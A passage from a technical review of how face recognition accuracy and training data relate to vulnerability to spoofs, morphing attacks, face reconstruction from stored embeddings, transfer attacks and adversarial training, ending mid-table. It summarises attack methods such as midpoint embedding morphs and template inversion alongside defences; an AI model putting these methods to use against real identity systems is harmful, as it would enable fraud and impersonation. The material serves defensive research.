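Attacks on the shared arrangement of faces may transfer better as models improve. McNeely-White and colleagues found that the weaker model of a pair generally limits how well the two embedding spaces can be aligned, and that models with very different accuracies tend to align less well. If accurate models converge on the same arrangement, attackers can use any good public model as a good surrogate for a commercial one.

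Accuracy could also work against these attacks by allowing a stricter threshold. For a threshold $\tau$ on the cosine, the formula for the subsphere means that the attacker needs about

$$k \ge d\,\tau^2$$

reference faces. With 512 dimensions, that is 60 faces at a cosine of 0.34 and 128 at 0.5. To avoid rejecting many more genuine users, Kim and colleagues didn't raise an existing model's threshold but trained a prototype from scratch to work at a higher one. With the same number of queries, the attack's success rate fell by more than 80% compared with the two open models.

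## Morphs, spoofs and reconstructed faces: when accuracy helps the attacker

Unlike master faces and adversarial perturbations, which work only when the model makes a mistake, a printed photograph of the victim works when the model correctly recognises the victim. The better a model recognises people in poor light or through a bad camera, the more readily it should accept such a photograph from an impostor.

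The training losses reward the network for giving all pictures of a person similar embeddings, whatever the lighting, camera or print quality. They contain no term for whether a living face was in front of the camera, so a photograph of a photograph counts as another picture of the same person.

### Photographs and screens held up to a camera

Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested this on five systems in *Deeply Vulnerable*. Three were neural networks, including a public version of FaceNet. The other two were ISV, an older method that models small patches of the face with hand-designed features, and ROC-SDK, a commercial product. The attacks used printed photographs, and photographs or videos shown on phones, tablets and monitors.

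The table gives results for three collections of spoofs combined. The first three columns of figures use a threshold set for an FMR of 0.001 on a separate group of people. The last column uses the threshold at the equal error rate (EER).

| System | Average of FMR and FNMR | Genuine attempts accepted | Spoofs accepted | Spoofs accepted at the EER threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
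| LightCNN | 1.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 1.9% | 96.2% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| ROC-SDK | 3.4% | 93.3% | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| ISV | 22.8% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 94.4% |

At the stricter threshold, the more accurate a system was, the more spoofs it accepted. ISV's spoof acceptance rate was low, but it also turned away 45% of genuine users. At the EER threshold the pattern holds only partly, because ISV made more errors than ROC-SDK (7.3% against 4.9%) and also accepted more spoofs. ROC-SDK failed to produce an embedding for some images, and Mohammadi and colleagues suspect a quality check, so some of its resistance to spoofs may be unrelated to how it compares faces.

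The results on REPLAY-ATTACK, one of the three collections, fit the proposed mechanism well. At the stricter threshold, the older method, ISV, accepted 98.8% of genuine attempts but only 82.0% of spoofs, while the VGG-Face network accepted every genuine attempt and 99.8% of spoofs. ISV was apparently affected by something in the prints and screens that did not affect VGG-Face. But this sensitivity was not reliable, because on another collection, MSU-MFSD, ISV accepted slightly more spoofs than genuine attempts.

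Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy brings higher vulnerability. Their data support this for the step from older methods to neural networks, but can't show much about differences among accurate networks. The test groups contained only 47 people, and the best two networks already accepted nearly every spoof, which leaves almost no room for a newer model to do worse.

Face-swap videos made with neural networks give a similar result. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (2019) compared VGG-Face and FaceNet, which had EERs of 0.03% and 0.00% respectively on the original videos. FaceNet, which was also more accurate on LFW, was more vulnerable to the swaps. However, this compares only two models, and researchers have made few other such comparisons. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) notes that researchers have studied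 vulnerability to spoofs much less than recognition accuracy.

### The point midway between two people

An accomplice with a clean record might apply for a passport with a morph of their own face and a wanted person's, and the wanted person could then travel on it. The morph's embedding must be close enough to the embeddings of both faces.

Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, start from the best embedding a morph could have. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two people's embeddings, each of length one, the point with the smallest total cosine distance to both is

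$$m = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\|x_1+x_2\|} .$$

This point lies midway between the two embeddings, so if they are an angle $\theta$ apart, $m$ is $\theta/2$ from each. Two strangers are typically about 90 degrees apart, so the midpoint is 45 degrees from each. For several of the newer models that Terhörst and colleagues tested, an FMR of 0.001 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30, or 73 degrees. A threshold that rejects nearly all strangers therefore still accepts the midpoint by a wide margin.

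At the border, the system compares the morph with a fresh photograph, whose embedding $y$ differs from $x_1$. Let $c$ be the cosine between $y$ and $x_1$. If the difference between the two photographs has nothing to do with the second person, then

$$y \cdot m = c\,\cos(\theta/2) .$$

For strangers 90 degrees apart, replacing a real photograph with the morph multiplies the similarity by 0.71. At a threshold of 0.30, the morph therefore passes if two real photographs of the person have a similarity of at least 0.42. Suppose that this similarity is typically 0.40 on an older model and 0.65 on a newer one. The morph then scores 0.28 on the older model and fails, but scores 0.46 on the newer one and passes. If the threshold stays the same, a model that clusters each person's photographs more tightly is easier to attack with a morph.

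An operator could respond with a stricter threshold. If a model gave every pair of photographs of the same person a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9, morphs of strangers would score between 0.42 and 0.64. A threshold just above 0.64 would stop all of them and reject only the lowest-scoring genuine pairs. But attackers can choose an accomplice who looks like them. If the two people's embeddings are 60 degrees apart, the factor rises from 0.71 to 0.87, and their morphs would score up to 0.78. A threshold high enough to stop these morphs would also reject many genuine travellers.

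### From the midpoint to a picture

The traditional method warps both face photographs until their landmarks line up, then averages the pixels. Later methods average the inputs of an image generator. Colbois and colleagues instead compute the midpoint between the two faces' embeddings and feed it to a network trained to turn embeddings back into faces.

They tested every method except the traditional one on two models, with thresholds set at an FMR of 0.001. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen new photograph of each contributor matches the morph. The source photographs come from a collection called FRGC.

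| How the morph was made | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, decoded for the model under attack | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Midpoint, decoded for the other model | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| MIPGAN, a search over generator inputs | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Averaged generator inputs, one list per layer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Averaged generator inputs, a single list | 1.4% | 3.6% |

The morphs in the last row, made with the approach of *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022), posed little threat to either model. The midpoint morphs were far more effective and took less than a second each, compared with about 47 seconds for MIPGAN. They also transferred well, which fits the evidence that separately trained models arrange faces in similar ways. But they look blurred outside the face, and a version that produced realistic portraits had a match rate of only 6% to 23%.

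ArcFace and ElasticFace are too alike to show how vulnerability varies with accuracy. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems* (2020) compared ArcFace with a commercial system from Cognitec and found the commercial system more vulnerable to both landmark and StyleGAN morphs. The paper attributes this to Cognitec's higher accuracy, but comparing two systems can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of their other differences.

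### What NIST's tests show about accuracy

NIST's tests include many more systems. With every threshold set to a false match rate of 0.0001, its *FATE MORPH* page plots the share of morphs that match both contributors against the share of ordinary genuine comparisons that the algorithm wrongly rejects. In 2020, NIST's Mei Ngan summed up the pattern in Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*: "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks".

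The pattern has exceptions. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, picked out several algorithms from the plot.

| Algorithm | Genuine comparisons missed | Morphs matching both people |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| A generic algorithm | 1.2% | 39% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| visteam_001, designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

Cybercore-002 accepts considerably fewer morphs than the generic algorithm, although it would accept more if accuracy alone determined vulnerability. The algorithm designed to resist morphs accepts an eighth as many as the generic one but wrongly rejects nine times as many genuine comparisons. Those errors explain only a little of its resistance, because if both contributors to a morph used their own genuine photographs, both would still pass about 79% of the time ($0.888^2$), compared with 4.8% for a morph. An algorithm can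 therefore learn to tell morphs from genuine photographs, though this one lost considerable ordinary accuracy in doing so.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan showed in 2026 that five leading developers' miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

Fixing the FMR at 0.0001 may make the most accurate algorithms look worse than they need to be. An algorithm that wrongly rejects very few genuine users could run at a much stricter threshold, which would stop some morphs. NIST hopes that the morphing problem "may naturally go away" if developers work on telling twins apart. Geometry gives this hope some support, since an algorithm that tells twins apart has to place their faces farther apart than the threshold. But it would also have to keep each twin's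 own photographs very close together.

### Faces rebuilt from stored embeddings

The networks that decode midpoints came from research on stolen data. Face recognition systems usually store embeddings instead of photographs. *DiffMI* (2025) points out that embeddings keep enough detail about identity to rebuild a recognisable face, although operators often treat them as anonymous. Victims of such a theft cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

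Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space*, train a network $G$ to turn an embedding $x$ into a face. For each training photograph $I$, with embedding $x$, they minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|I-G(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|F(I)-F(G(x))\|^2 ,$$

where $F$ is a face recognition model whose weights the attacker has. The first term makes the picture resemble the original, and the second makes $F$ give both pictures similar embeddings. The network doesn't draw the face itself. It produces inputs for the generator StyleGAN3, and a second network checks during training that these inputs look like ones the generator normally receives. The result is a sharp, realistic portrait.

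In the easiest version of the attack, the attacker has the weights of the model that produced the stolen embedding and attacks the same system. In the hardest version, the attacker can only query that model, trains with a different one and attacks a system that uses a third. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel report high success rates with and without access to the first model's weights, and systems that used other models also accepted the reconstructed faces. They submitted the images digitally, so printed copies might succeed less often.

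Six sample reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings had similarities of 0.60 to 0.82 to the original photograph, far above a threshold of 0.30. An attacker usually has to match a different photograph of the same person, which is harder. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) calls this a type-II attack, and calls matching the original photograph a type-I attack. If two real photographs of a person have a similarity of 0.65, and the errors in the reconstruction are unrelated to the differences between them, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.7 to one photograph would score about 0.46 against the other, which is still above the threshold.

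Attackers can reconstruct a face from only part of its embedding. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) trained a network to do this and found that current face recognition systems were vulnerable. This is less surprising given Gong and colleagues' finding that face embeddings vary mainly in a small number of dimensions. DiffMI, an attack that needs no training for each new target, reportedly succeeded 84% to 93% of the time against systems designed to resist reconstruction.

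It is unclear whether more accurate models are easier to attack with reconstructed faces. *Vulnerability of State-of-the-Art Face Recognition Models to Template Inversion Attack* (2024) attacked 31 models with various architectures and losses. Its abstract concludes that an attacker can use reconstructed faces to get into the systems, but it doesn't report a trend with accuracy. In theory, higher accuracy could help or hinder the attacker. A better model keeps more of what distinguishes one person from another, which helps the attacker rebuild the face, and it tolerates more flaws in the rebuilt image. But it also lets the operator set a stricter threshold for a match.

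Accuracy may help the attacker indirectly by making models more alike. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) uses a single large face generator for many recognition models, with a small adapter network that translates each model's embeddings into the kind the generator accepts. Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* reports that 600 training images were enough for the adapter to outperform earlier methods, and that 10,000 brought it close to its best performance. McNeely-White and colleagues found that the embedding spaces of accurate models align better than those of weak models, so translation between them should be easier. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing reconstruction from weak and strong models at the same FMR.

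### Separate detectors

The usual reply is that recognition models shouldn't have to stop these attacks. A recognition model identifies whose face an image shows, and a separate detector can check whether the image is a spoof or a morph.

With a good spoof detector, the more accurate recognition model is clearly the better choice. If a detector stopped 95% of the spoofs in Mohammadi and colleagues' test, whichever recognition system followed it, 4.2% of all spoofs would get through with ROC-SDK and 5.0% with FaceNet. But the comparison turns away 6.7% of genuine users with ROC-SDK and only 0.5% with FaceNet.

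Detectors can do very well on familiar attacks. In *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, George and Marcel (2019) trained a network to judge many small regions of each video frame as well as the whole. It made no errors on the test set of REPLAY-MOBILE, the dataset whose spoofs FaceNet accepted 99.8% of the time. New cameras and new kinds of spoof are harder. Attackers can also try to fool a detector by altering pixels, because it is a neural network. In *Robustness of AI-Based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Identity Proofing*, a 2026 presentation from the Alan Turing Institute, Zakariyya reports that training on the hardest examples made detectors more robust to two such attacks. The tests used one dataset and did not cover attackers who bypass the camera with a false video stream.

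Morph detectors started out much less accurate. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph, while a differential detector compares it with a trusted live picture, such as one from a border gate. Ngan and colleagues tested both kinds on 323 handmade morphs, allowing false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs. In September 2019, every detector missed every morph. Two years later, the best still missed 98.5%. By November 2022, a differential detector from the German company secunet had cut the miss rate to 35.7%, while the next best detector missed 95.4%.

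Single-image detectors have trouble with unfamiliar morphing methods. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* reports that their accuracy can be high on morphs made with known software but drops sharply otherwise, while differential detection achieves 72% to 90%. Colbois and colleagues found that a general detector of generated images had an EER of 7% to 12% on the most effective kind of their new midpoint morphs, compared with 0.2% on MIPGAN morphs.

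At the 2026 workshop, Ngan said that a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs at one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs. False alarms are a serious problem at a border because morphs are rare there. If one traveller in 10,000 carried a morph, a million travellers would include 100 morphs. The detector would catch 72 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 139 for every morph caught. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

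Accurate models match a morph to both of its sources, which makes them vulnerable but can also help to catch morphs when someone renews a document. If the issuing office searches its database for the new photograph and finds strong matches with two different people, the photograph may be a morph. Ngan and colleagues found that this could work for renewals with few false alarms, but not for first applications, where the database holds no earlier photographs of the people in the morph.

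Issuing offices can also take the photograph themselves, so applicants cannot submit a morph. Ngan and colleagues listed Norway and Sweden as countries that use this live enrolment, with Germany due to follow in 2025.

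## What a larger training set changes

Much of the rise in face recognition accuracy came with larger training sets. Developers usually changed the network and the loss function at the same time, so it is hard to tell how the extra data affected robustness. A few experiments come close to isolating that effect.

### From half a million photographs to hundreds of millions

Nguyen and colleagues give the image counts for the first two sets in this table. The other figures are rounded from those the sets' creators published.

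| Training set | Year | Images | People | Images per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 2014 | 494,414 | 10,575 | 47 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 2016 | 10.5 million | 100,000 | 105 |
| MS1MV2 | 2018 | 5.8 million | 85,000 | 68 |
| Glint360K | 2020 | 17 million | 360,000 | 47 |
| WebFace260M | 2021 | 260 million | 4 million | 65 |
| WebFace260M, cleaned | 2021 | 42 million | 2 million | 21 |

MS1MV2 is a version of MS-Celeb-1M with many of the mislabeled photographs removed. Automatic cleaning reduced WebFace260M to about a sixth of its images. The cleaned WebFace set has almost 190 times as many people as CASIA-WebFace, but fewer than half as many photographs per person.

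Most of these photographs come from the web, and the people in them never agreed to their use. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019. Researchers have since turned to synthetic faces, which require a generator to produce varied pictures of each invented person without making two people look too alike. According to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), early synthetic sets produced less accurate models than real photographs did, but newer ones such as Vec2Face and VariFace match real data and sometimes beat it. *If It's Not Enough, Make It So* (2024) reports good results from mixing synthetic and real faces. Both papers compare recognition accuracy, which isn't evidence about how hard the models are to attack.

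### More people and more photographs of each

Adding more photographs of the same people to a training set has a different effect from adding new people. It teaches the network to ignore differences such as age, lighting and pose, so each person's embeddings form a tighter cluster. This makes the system more likely to accept genuine users, but also spoofs and morphs.

With more people in the training set, the network has to make finer distinctions. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like a given person to confuse the network, a set of 10,575 people has about a 10% chance of containing such a lookalike, while a set of 2 million contains about 20. Learning to tell lookalikes apart should also help with people outside the training set, so the false match rate (FMR) falls.

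The embedding space has room for more identities as the training set grows. If the centres of 10,575 identities lay at random on a sphere in 512 dimensions, a typical centre would be about 80 degrees from its nearest neighbour. With 2 million identities, the angle would be only about three degrees smaller.

Training on more people should help most against master faces, which depend on different people's embeddings being close together. There is less reason to expect it to protect against small changes to an image, because the training loss still doesn't limit how far such changes can move the embedding.

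### What the master-face models can tell us about data

The LFW tests by Friedlander and colleagues included two models trained on CASIA-WebFace (FaceNet and SphereFace) and three trained on MS1MV2 (MagFace and the two ElasticFace models). MS1MV2 has 12 times as many images as CASIA-WebFace. Nine master faces covered five to seven times as many people on the CASIA-WebFace models as on the MS1MV2 models.

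FaceNet and SphereFace differ in architecture and loss, yet their coverage was almost identical, so the training set is a plausible cause of the gap between the two groups. But the newer models also share a much deeper architecture, iResNet100, so depth could explain the gap equally well.

Dlib's results suggest that more training images are not enough on their own. According to its documentation, Dlib was trained on about 3 million images of 7,485 people, which is six times as many images as CASIA-WebFace but fewer people. Yet on RFW, Dlib was easier to attack with master faces than FaceNet or SphereFace at a similar FMR. This fits the idea that the number of people matters more than the number of images, although Dlib also differs from the other two systems in architecture, loss and embedding size.

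RFW is a doubtful test of the newer models because it shares a source with their training set, and Friedlander and colleagues don't report removing people who appear in both. MagFace and ElasticFace were therefore probably trained on many of the people in the test, perhaps on the same photographs. During training, the loss pushes those people's centres apart, so a single master face would be less likely to match several of them. RFW may make the newer models look safer than they would be with customers who weren't in the training set.

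This overlap can't explain the whole difference, because the newer models also did much better on LFW, whose photographs come from another source. But LFW consists of public figures, so some of them may also appear in MS1MV2, which is a collection of celebrities. Researchers could test the effect of the overlap by measuring coverage separately for people who are in MS1MV2 and people who aren't.

### One architecture, two training sets

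Nguyen and colleagues tested two models with the same architecture, which comes closer to a controlled test. One was trained on CASIA-WebFace and the other on MS-Celeb-1M, which has 21 times as many images. The model trained on MS-Celeb-1M was harder to attack. The comparison is still imperfect, because MS-Celeb-1M has both more people and more photographs of each person, and other training settings may have differed.

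The training set also determined where the crowded regions were. The master face matched about a third of the people in LFW on the model trained on CASIA-WebFace, but less than 1% on the model trained on MS-Celeb. The MS-Celeb model's own master face matched 0.4% of people on the CASIA-WebFace model, fewer than an ordinary face would.

The table breaks down Nguyen and colleagues' counts of successful attacks, for master faces built with a single model and database.

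| What the attacker's model shared with the target | Enrolled people from the database used in the search | Enrolled people from another database |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training set | 9 of 12 | 7 of 24 |
| Training set only | 6 of 16 | 3 of 32 |
| Architecture only | 0 of 8 | 1 of 16 |
| Neither | 2 of 24 | 1 of 48 |

For master faces, sharing a training set helped the attacker more than sharing an architecture. Tong and colleagues found the opposite for image perturbations. Both results can be true if the training data largely determines which people the embedding places close together, while the architecture has more effect on how the embedding responds to pixel changes. But the counts are small, and a master face could qualify as a success by matching only slightly more people than an ordinary face.

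### A controlled test of attacks from surrogate models

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, varied the amount of training data while keeping the architecture fixed. They drew sets of different sizes from a collection of about 4 million photographs, with roughly six photographs per person in each set, so the larger sets had more people but not more photographs of each.

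For every test, they trained one target model and four surrogates. They used the C&W attack to build perturbations that fooled the surrogates, then tested those perturbations on the target. These were closed-set systems, so dodging succeeded if the target gave any wrong name, and impersonation succeeded if it gave the victim's name. The table gives the results for ResNet-101, a 101-layer network.

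| Images used to train the target | Images used to train each surrogate | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 60,000 | 71.2% | 14.5% |
| 1.9 million | 60,000 | 34.5% | 7.1% |
| 600,000 | 600,000 | 98.0% | 24.6% |
| 1.9 million | 600,000 | 81.3% | 17.5% |
| 1.9 million | 1.9 million | 98.8% | 25.2% |

When the attacker's surrogate models were trained on only 60,000 images, roughly tripling the target's training data halved the attacker's success. Increasing both training sets from 600,000 to 1.9 million images gave no protection. Two other architectures, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, showed the same pattern. Having more data than the attacker protected the target, but an attacker can remove that advantage by collecting more photographs.

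The last row is slightly less reliable than the others because the collection was too small to give four surrogates and a target separate sets of 1.9 million images. The surrogates must have shared much of their data, which would normally weaken the attack, but it still succeeded almost every time.

An attacker can also make up for a smaller training set by concentrating on two people, the attacker and the victim. Tang and colleagues created extra training images by blending photographs of the attacker, the victim and other people in different proportions. They then adjusted the surrogates so that the distance between embeddings grew in proportion to the blend. This raised the success rate of impersonation from about 20% to 50%, even though the surrogates had a tenth of the target's training data and half as many layers. Against a commercial system trained on more than 20 million images,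 the attack used 4 million images and had success rates of 62% for impersonation and 89% for dodging. Duplicating the two people's existing photographs had hardly helped.

The blending method came from an observation about larger training sets. Tang and colleagues gradually blended one person's photograph into another's and measured how far the embedding moved at each step. For ResNet-101, the average curve of these measurements deviated from a straight line by 0.028 with 60,000 training images and by 0.011 with 4 million. This might mean that more data makes the embedding change more evenly as the pixels change, which would help the system resist small image changes.

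But the curve is an average over 10,000 pairs of photographs. If the embedding jumped from one person to the other at a random point in each blend, the average would still be a straight line. The blends also provide little information about the directions a gradient attack would choose. The smoother average is therefore weak evidence that more data makes a model harder to attack.

The experiment has other limits as a guide to deployed systems. The people attacked were in the training sets of both the target and the surrogates, which isn't true of most deployed systems. The attack also had to make the surrogates score the wrong name higher by a fixed margin, and the image change needed to do that may depend on how much data the surrogates were trained on. Finally, Tang and colleagues measured only transfer, so their results aren't evidence about an attacker who has the target's weights.

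### Thirty-six general image models

Tests on models that recognise objects cover a much wider range of training sets. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image that it had classified correctly. The average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, roughly followed

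$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}) .$$

A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. Over the whole range of training set sizes, an 18,000-fold increase, the predicted rate falls from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a larger drop of 13.4 points.

Larger models usually have larger training sets, so these two effects overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times as much data accounted for only 0.46 points and ten times as many parameters for 12.5. But two closer comparisons suggest that the joint fit may understate the effect of data:

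- Two versions of MetaCLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images, have almost the same architecture. With 400 million training images, the average success rate was 27.1%, and with 2.5 billion it was 24.3%. This corresponds to 3.5 points for each tenfold increase.
- BEiTv2, a vision transformer, went from 25.4% to 20.1% when its later training used 14 million images instead of 1.2 million, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The larger set also had many more categories, which may have helped.

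More data didn't help against every alteration. The densest geometric mask fooled the larger MetaCLIP model on 72.7% of images and the smaller one on 69.0%.

The result for model size is also less general than the fitted line suggests. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that deeper networks within one family tend to be more robust, but that parameter count does not predict robustness across architectures.

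Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training data can matter more than its quantity. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, learned from 142 million selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two SigLIP models were almost as robust but learned from about 155 times as many images. DINOv2 also has a different training objective, so data selection may not be the only reason it was more robust.

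Filtering training data can also introduce weaknesses. One CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered images did well on average, but the most opaque circular mask fooled it 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the model trained on 400 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Similarly, cleaning a face dataset might make a network easier to fool with a sticker or patch if it removes faces partly covered by masks, scarves or large glasses.

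### Why the result may not carry over to faces

In this study, Zimmerli and colleagues use "attack" for image changes that are much weaker than gradient attacks and are chosen without using the model's gradients. They shifted colours at random, laid semi-transparent patterns over the images and moved objects onto new backgrounds. They also used existing collections of corrupted photographs and of artistic pictures such as paintings and sketches. They leave gradient attacks to future work.

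A large collection of web images contains many sketches, blurred photographs and oddly coloured pictures, so a model trained on it has learned from images like those in the test. More data helped most on the artistic pictures. But ordinary photographs don't contain perturbations computed from the model's own gradients, so collecting more of them doesn't train the model on such perturbations.

In the earlier benchmarks, gradient attacks tended to need larger image changes to fool the face models that were more accurate on corrupted images. More data might therefore help a little indirectly, if it improves that accuracy.

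### Why robust learning may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy does. Their main model has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise} ,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers, each typically about 1 in size. The noise is independent in each coordinate and has standard deviation $\sigma$, which can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

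One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. It gives a poor estimate of each coordinate, but the errors are random and mostly cancel over a large number of coordinates. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can keep the errors from canceling by making every change in the direction that exploits them.

With $n$ examples, averaging reduces the error in each coordinate to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker then gains about $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ per coordinate, while the true signal contributes about 1. The signal wins only if $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, so at the highest noise level the learner needs roughly

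$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d} .$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better in this model. For a fixed $\epsilon$, doubling an image's width and height quadruples $d$ and doubles the data needed.

The theorem gives a minimum amount of training data for one simple distribution. It doesn't show that any network becomes robust with enough data, and the minimum depends on the data. In a second model, where each pixel has only two possible values, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each pixel value first makes one training example enough, even under attack.

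Face recognition also differs from both models because it involves thousands of identities and mainly compares people outside the training set. It therefore isn't clear whether $n$ should count images or people. The theorem gives a reason why a training set large enough for 99.8% accuracy could still be too small for robustness, but developers can't use it to calculate how large the set should be.

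### Why more data may need a larger model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how smooth a model can be if it fits its training data very closely. For $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that the greatest speed $L$ at which the output can change with the input is at least about

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

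leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

If the number of parameters stays the same, this minimum speed rises with the size of the training set. MS1MV2 has about 12 times as many images as CASIA-WebFace, so the minimum would be 3.4 times as high. Keeping the minimum unchanged would take a network with 12 times as many parameters. A larger training set could therefore make a small network more fragile if the network still fits every example closely.

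The theorem applies only if the labels contain some noise and the model fits the training data so closely that it must have memorised some of that noise. The inputs must also be spread out in a genuinely high-dimensional way. Mislabelled photographs provide some noise in face datasets, but the bound does not apply to a network that ignores the wrong labels.

Choosing $d$ for faces is also hard. Setting $d$ to 37,632, the number of values in a 112 by 112 colour image, gives about 218 billion parameters for a smooth fit to MS1MV2, or 5,000 times as many as a typical IResNet50 has. But faces vary in far fewer dimensions. With $d = 16$, the highest of Gong and colleagues' main estimates for face embeddings, the figure is 93 million parameters, only about twice the size of an IResNet50. The theorem therefore can't show whether current face models are too small.

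A large network also isn't necessarily smooth, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for the smoothest fit. The bound concerns the steepest change anywhere in the network's input space, which may be far from any real photograph.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only a face model's training set and then measures its resistance to white-box attacks at a fixed FMR. Three training sets drawn from the cleaned WebFace collection would be enough for a first answer:

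| Set | People | Images per person | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 20 | 400,000 |
| B | 80,000 | 5 | 400,000 |
| C | 80,000 | 20 | 1.6 million |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of adding people, and comparing B with C would show the effect of adding photographs of each person. A and B have the same total number of images, so comparing them would show whether it is better to use those images for more people or for more photographs of each person.

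All the models should have the same architecture, loss and number of training steps. Testers should train on each set from several random starts to show how much results vary by chance. Nobody in the test data should appear in any training set. The testers should set each model's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.001 on the same pairs of images of different people, and also report the false non-match rate.

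Researchers would then use a strong gradient attack to find the smallest change that succeeds at dodging and the smallest that succeeds at impersonation, and run a new master-face search against each model. Repeating these tests with a network several times larger would show whether extra data helps more when the model has enough parameters to use it.

If C resisted master faces better than A but could be fooled by pixel changes no larger than those that fool A, then training on more people would be spreading out the embeddings without making them change more slowly as the pixels change. If fooling C also took larger pixel changes, collecting more ordinary training data would be a defence against gradient attacks, and how much larger the changes had to be would show whether the data was worth its cost.

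## Training for robustness and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns, which exposes it to pixel changes that ordinary photographs don't contain. It is the most effective defence researchers have tested against small pixel changes, but it makes networks worse at recognising unaltered faces.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each photograph. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst alteration of each photograph within a limit $\epsilon$. For face recognition, Yang and colleagues write this as

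$$\min_{\omega, W} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\eta_i),\, y_i,\, W\big) ,$$

where $\omega$ stands for the weights of the embedding network $f$, $W$ for the centres of the training identities, $y_i$ for the correct identity and $\eta_i$ for the alteration. Every batch takes two stages:

1. The inner search looks for the worst alteration. Yang and colleagues used nine gradient steps, each of which moved every pixel value by one level out of 255, and allowed a total change of eight levels.
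2. The outer update adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

The alterations go out of date when the weights change, so the search has to run again for every batch. If each search takes nine steps, training takes about ten times as much computation as usual.

In this version, the search looks for a change that makes the network misclassify a photograph as another person in the training set. Deployed systems compare embeddings instead, so Shapira and colleagues search for a change that makes a photograph's embedding less similar to that of another photograph of the same person. They then update the network to reduce a version of the triplet loss, in which the anchor is the altered photograph and the negative is the most similar photograph of a different person in the batch.

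Attacking the distance trains the network on the quantity that a real attacker manipulates. But the update compares each face only with the other people in its batch, which held 32 pairs in Shapira and colleagues' work, whereas a label attack compares it with the centres of all the training identities. Neither group tried both methods on the same network, so it isn't clear which works better.

### Nine defended models

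Yang and colleagues tested six adversarially trained models and three that transform the image before embedding it. The table compares them with five undefended IResNet50 models. It shows the median size of the smallest successful change, in levels out of 255. The C&W columns show the overall size of the change, and the last two columns show the largest change to any pixel value in a 20-step attack.

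| Defence | LFW accuracy | Dodging, C&W | Impersonation, C&W | Dodging, 20 steps | Impersonation, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (five models) | 99.2–99.7% | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.9–1.4 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
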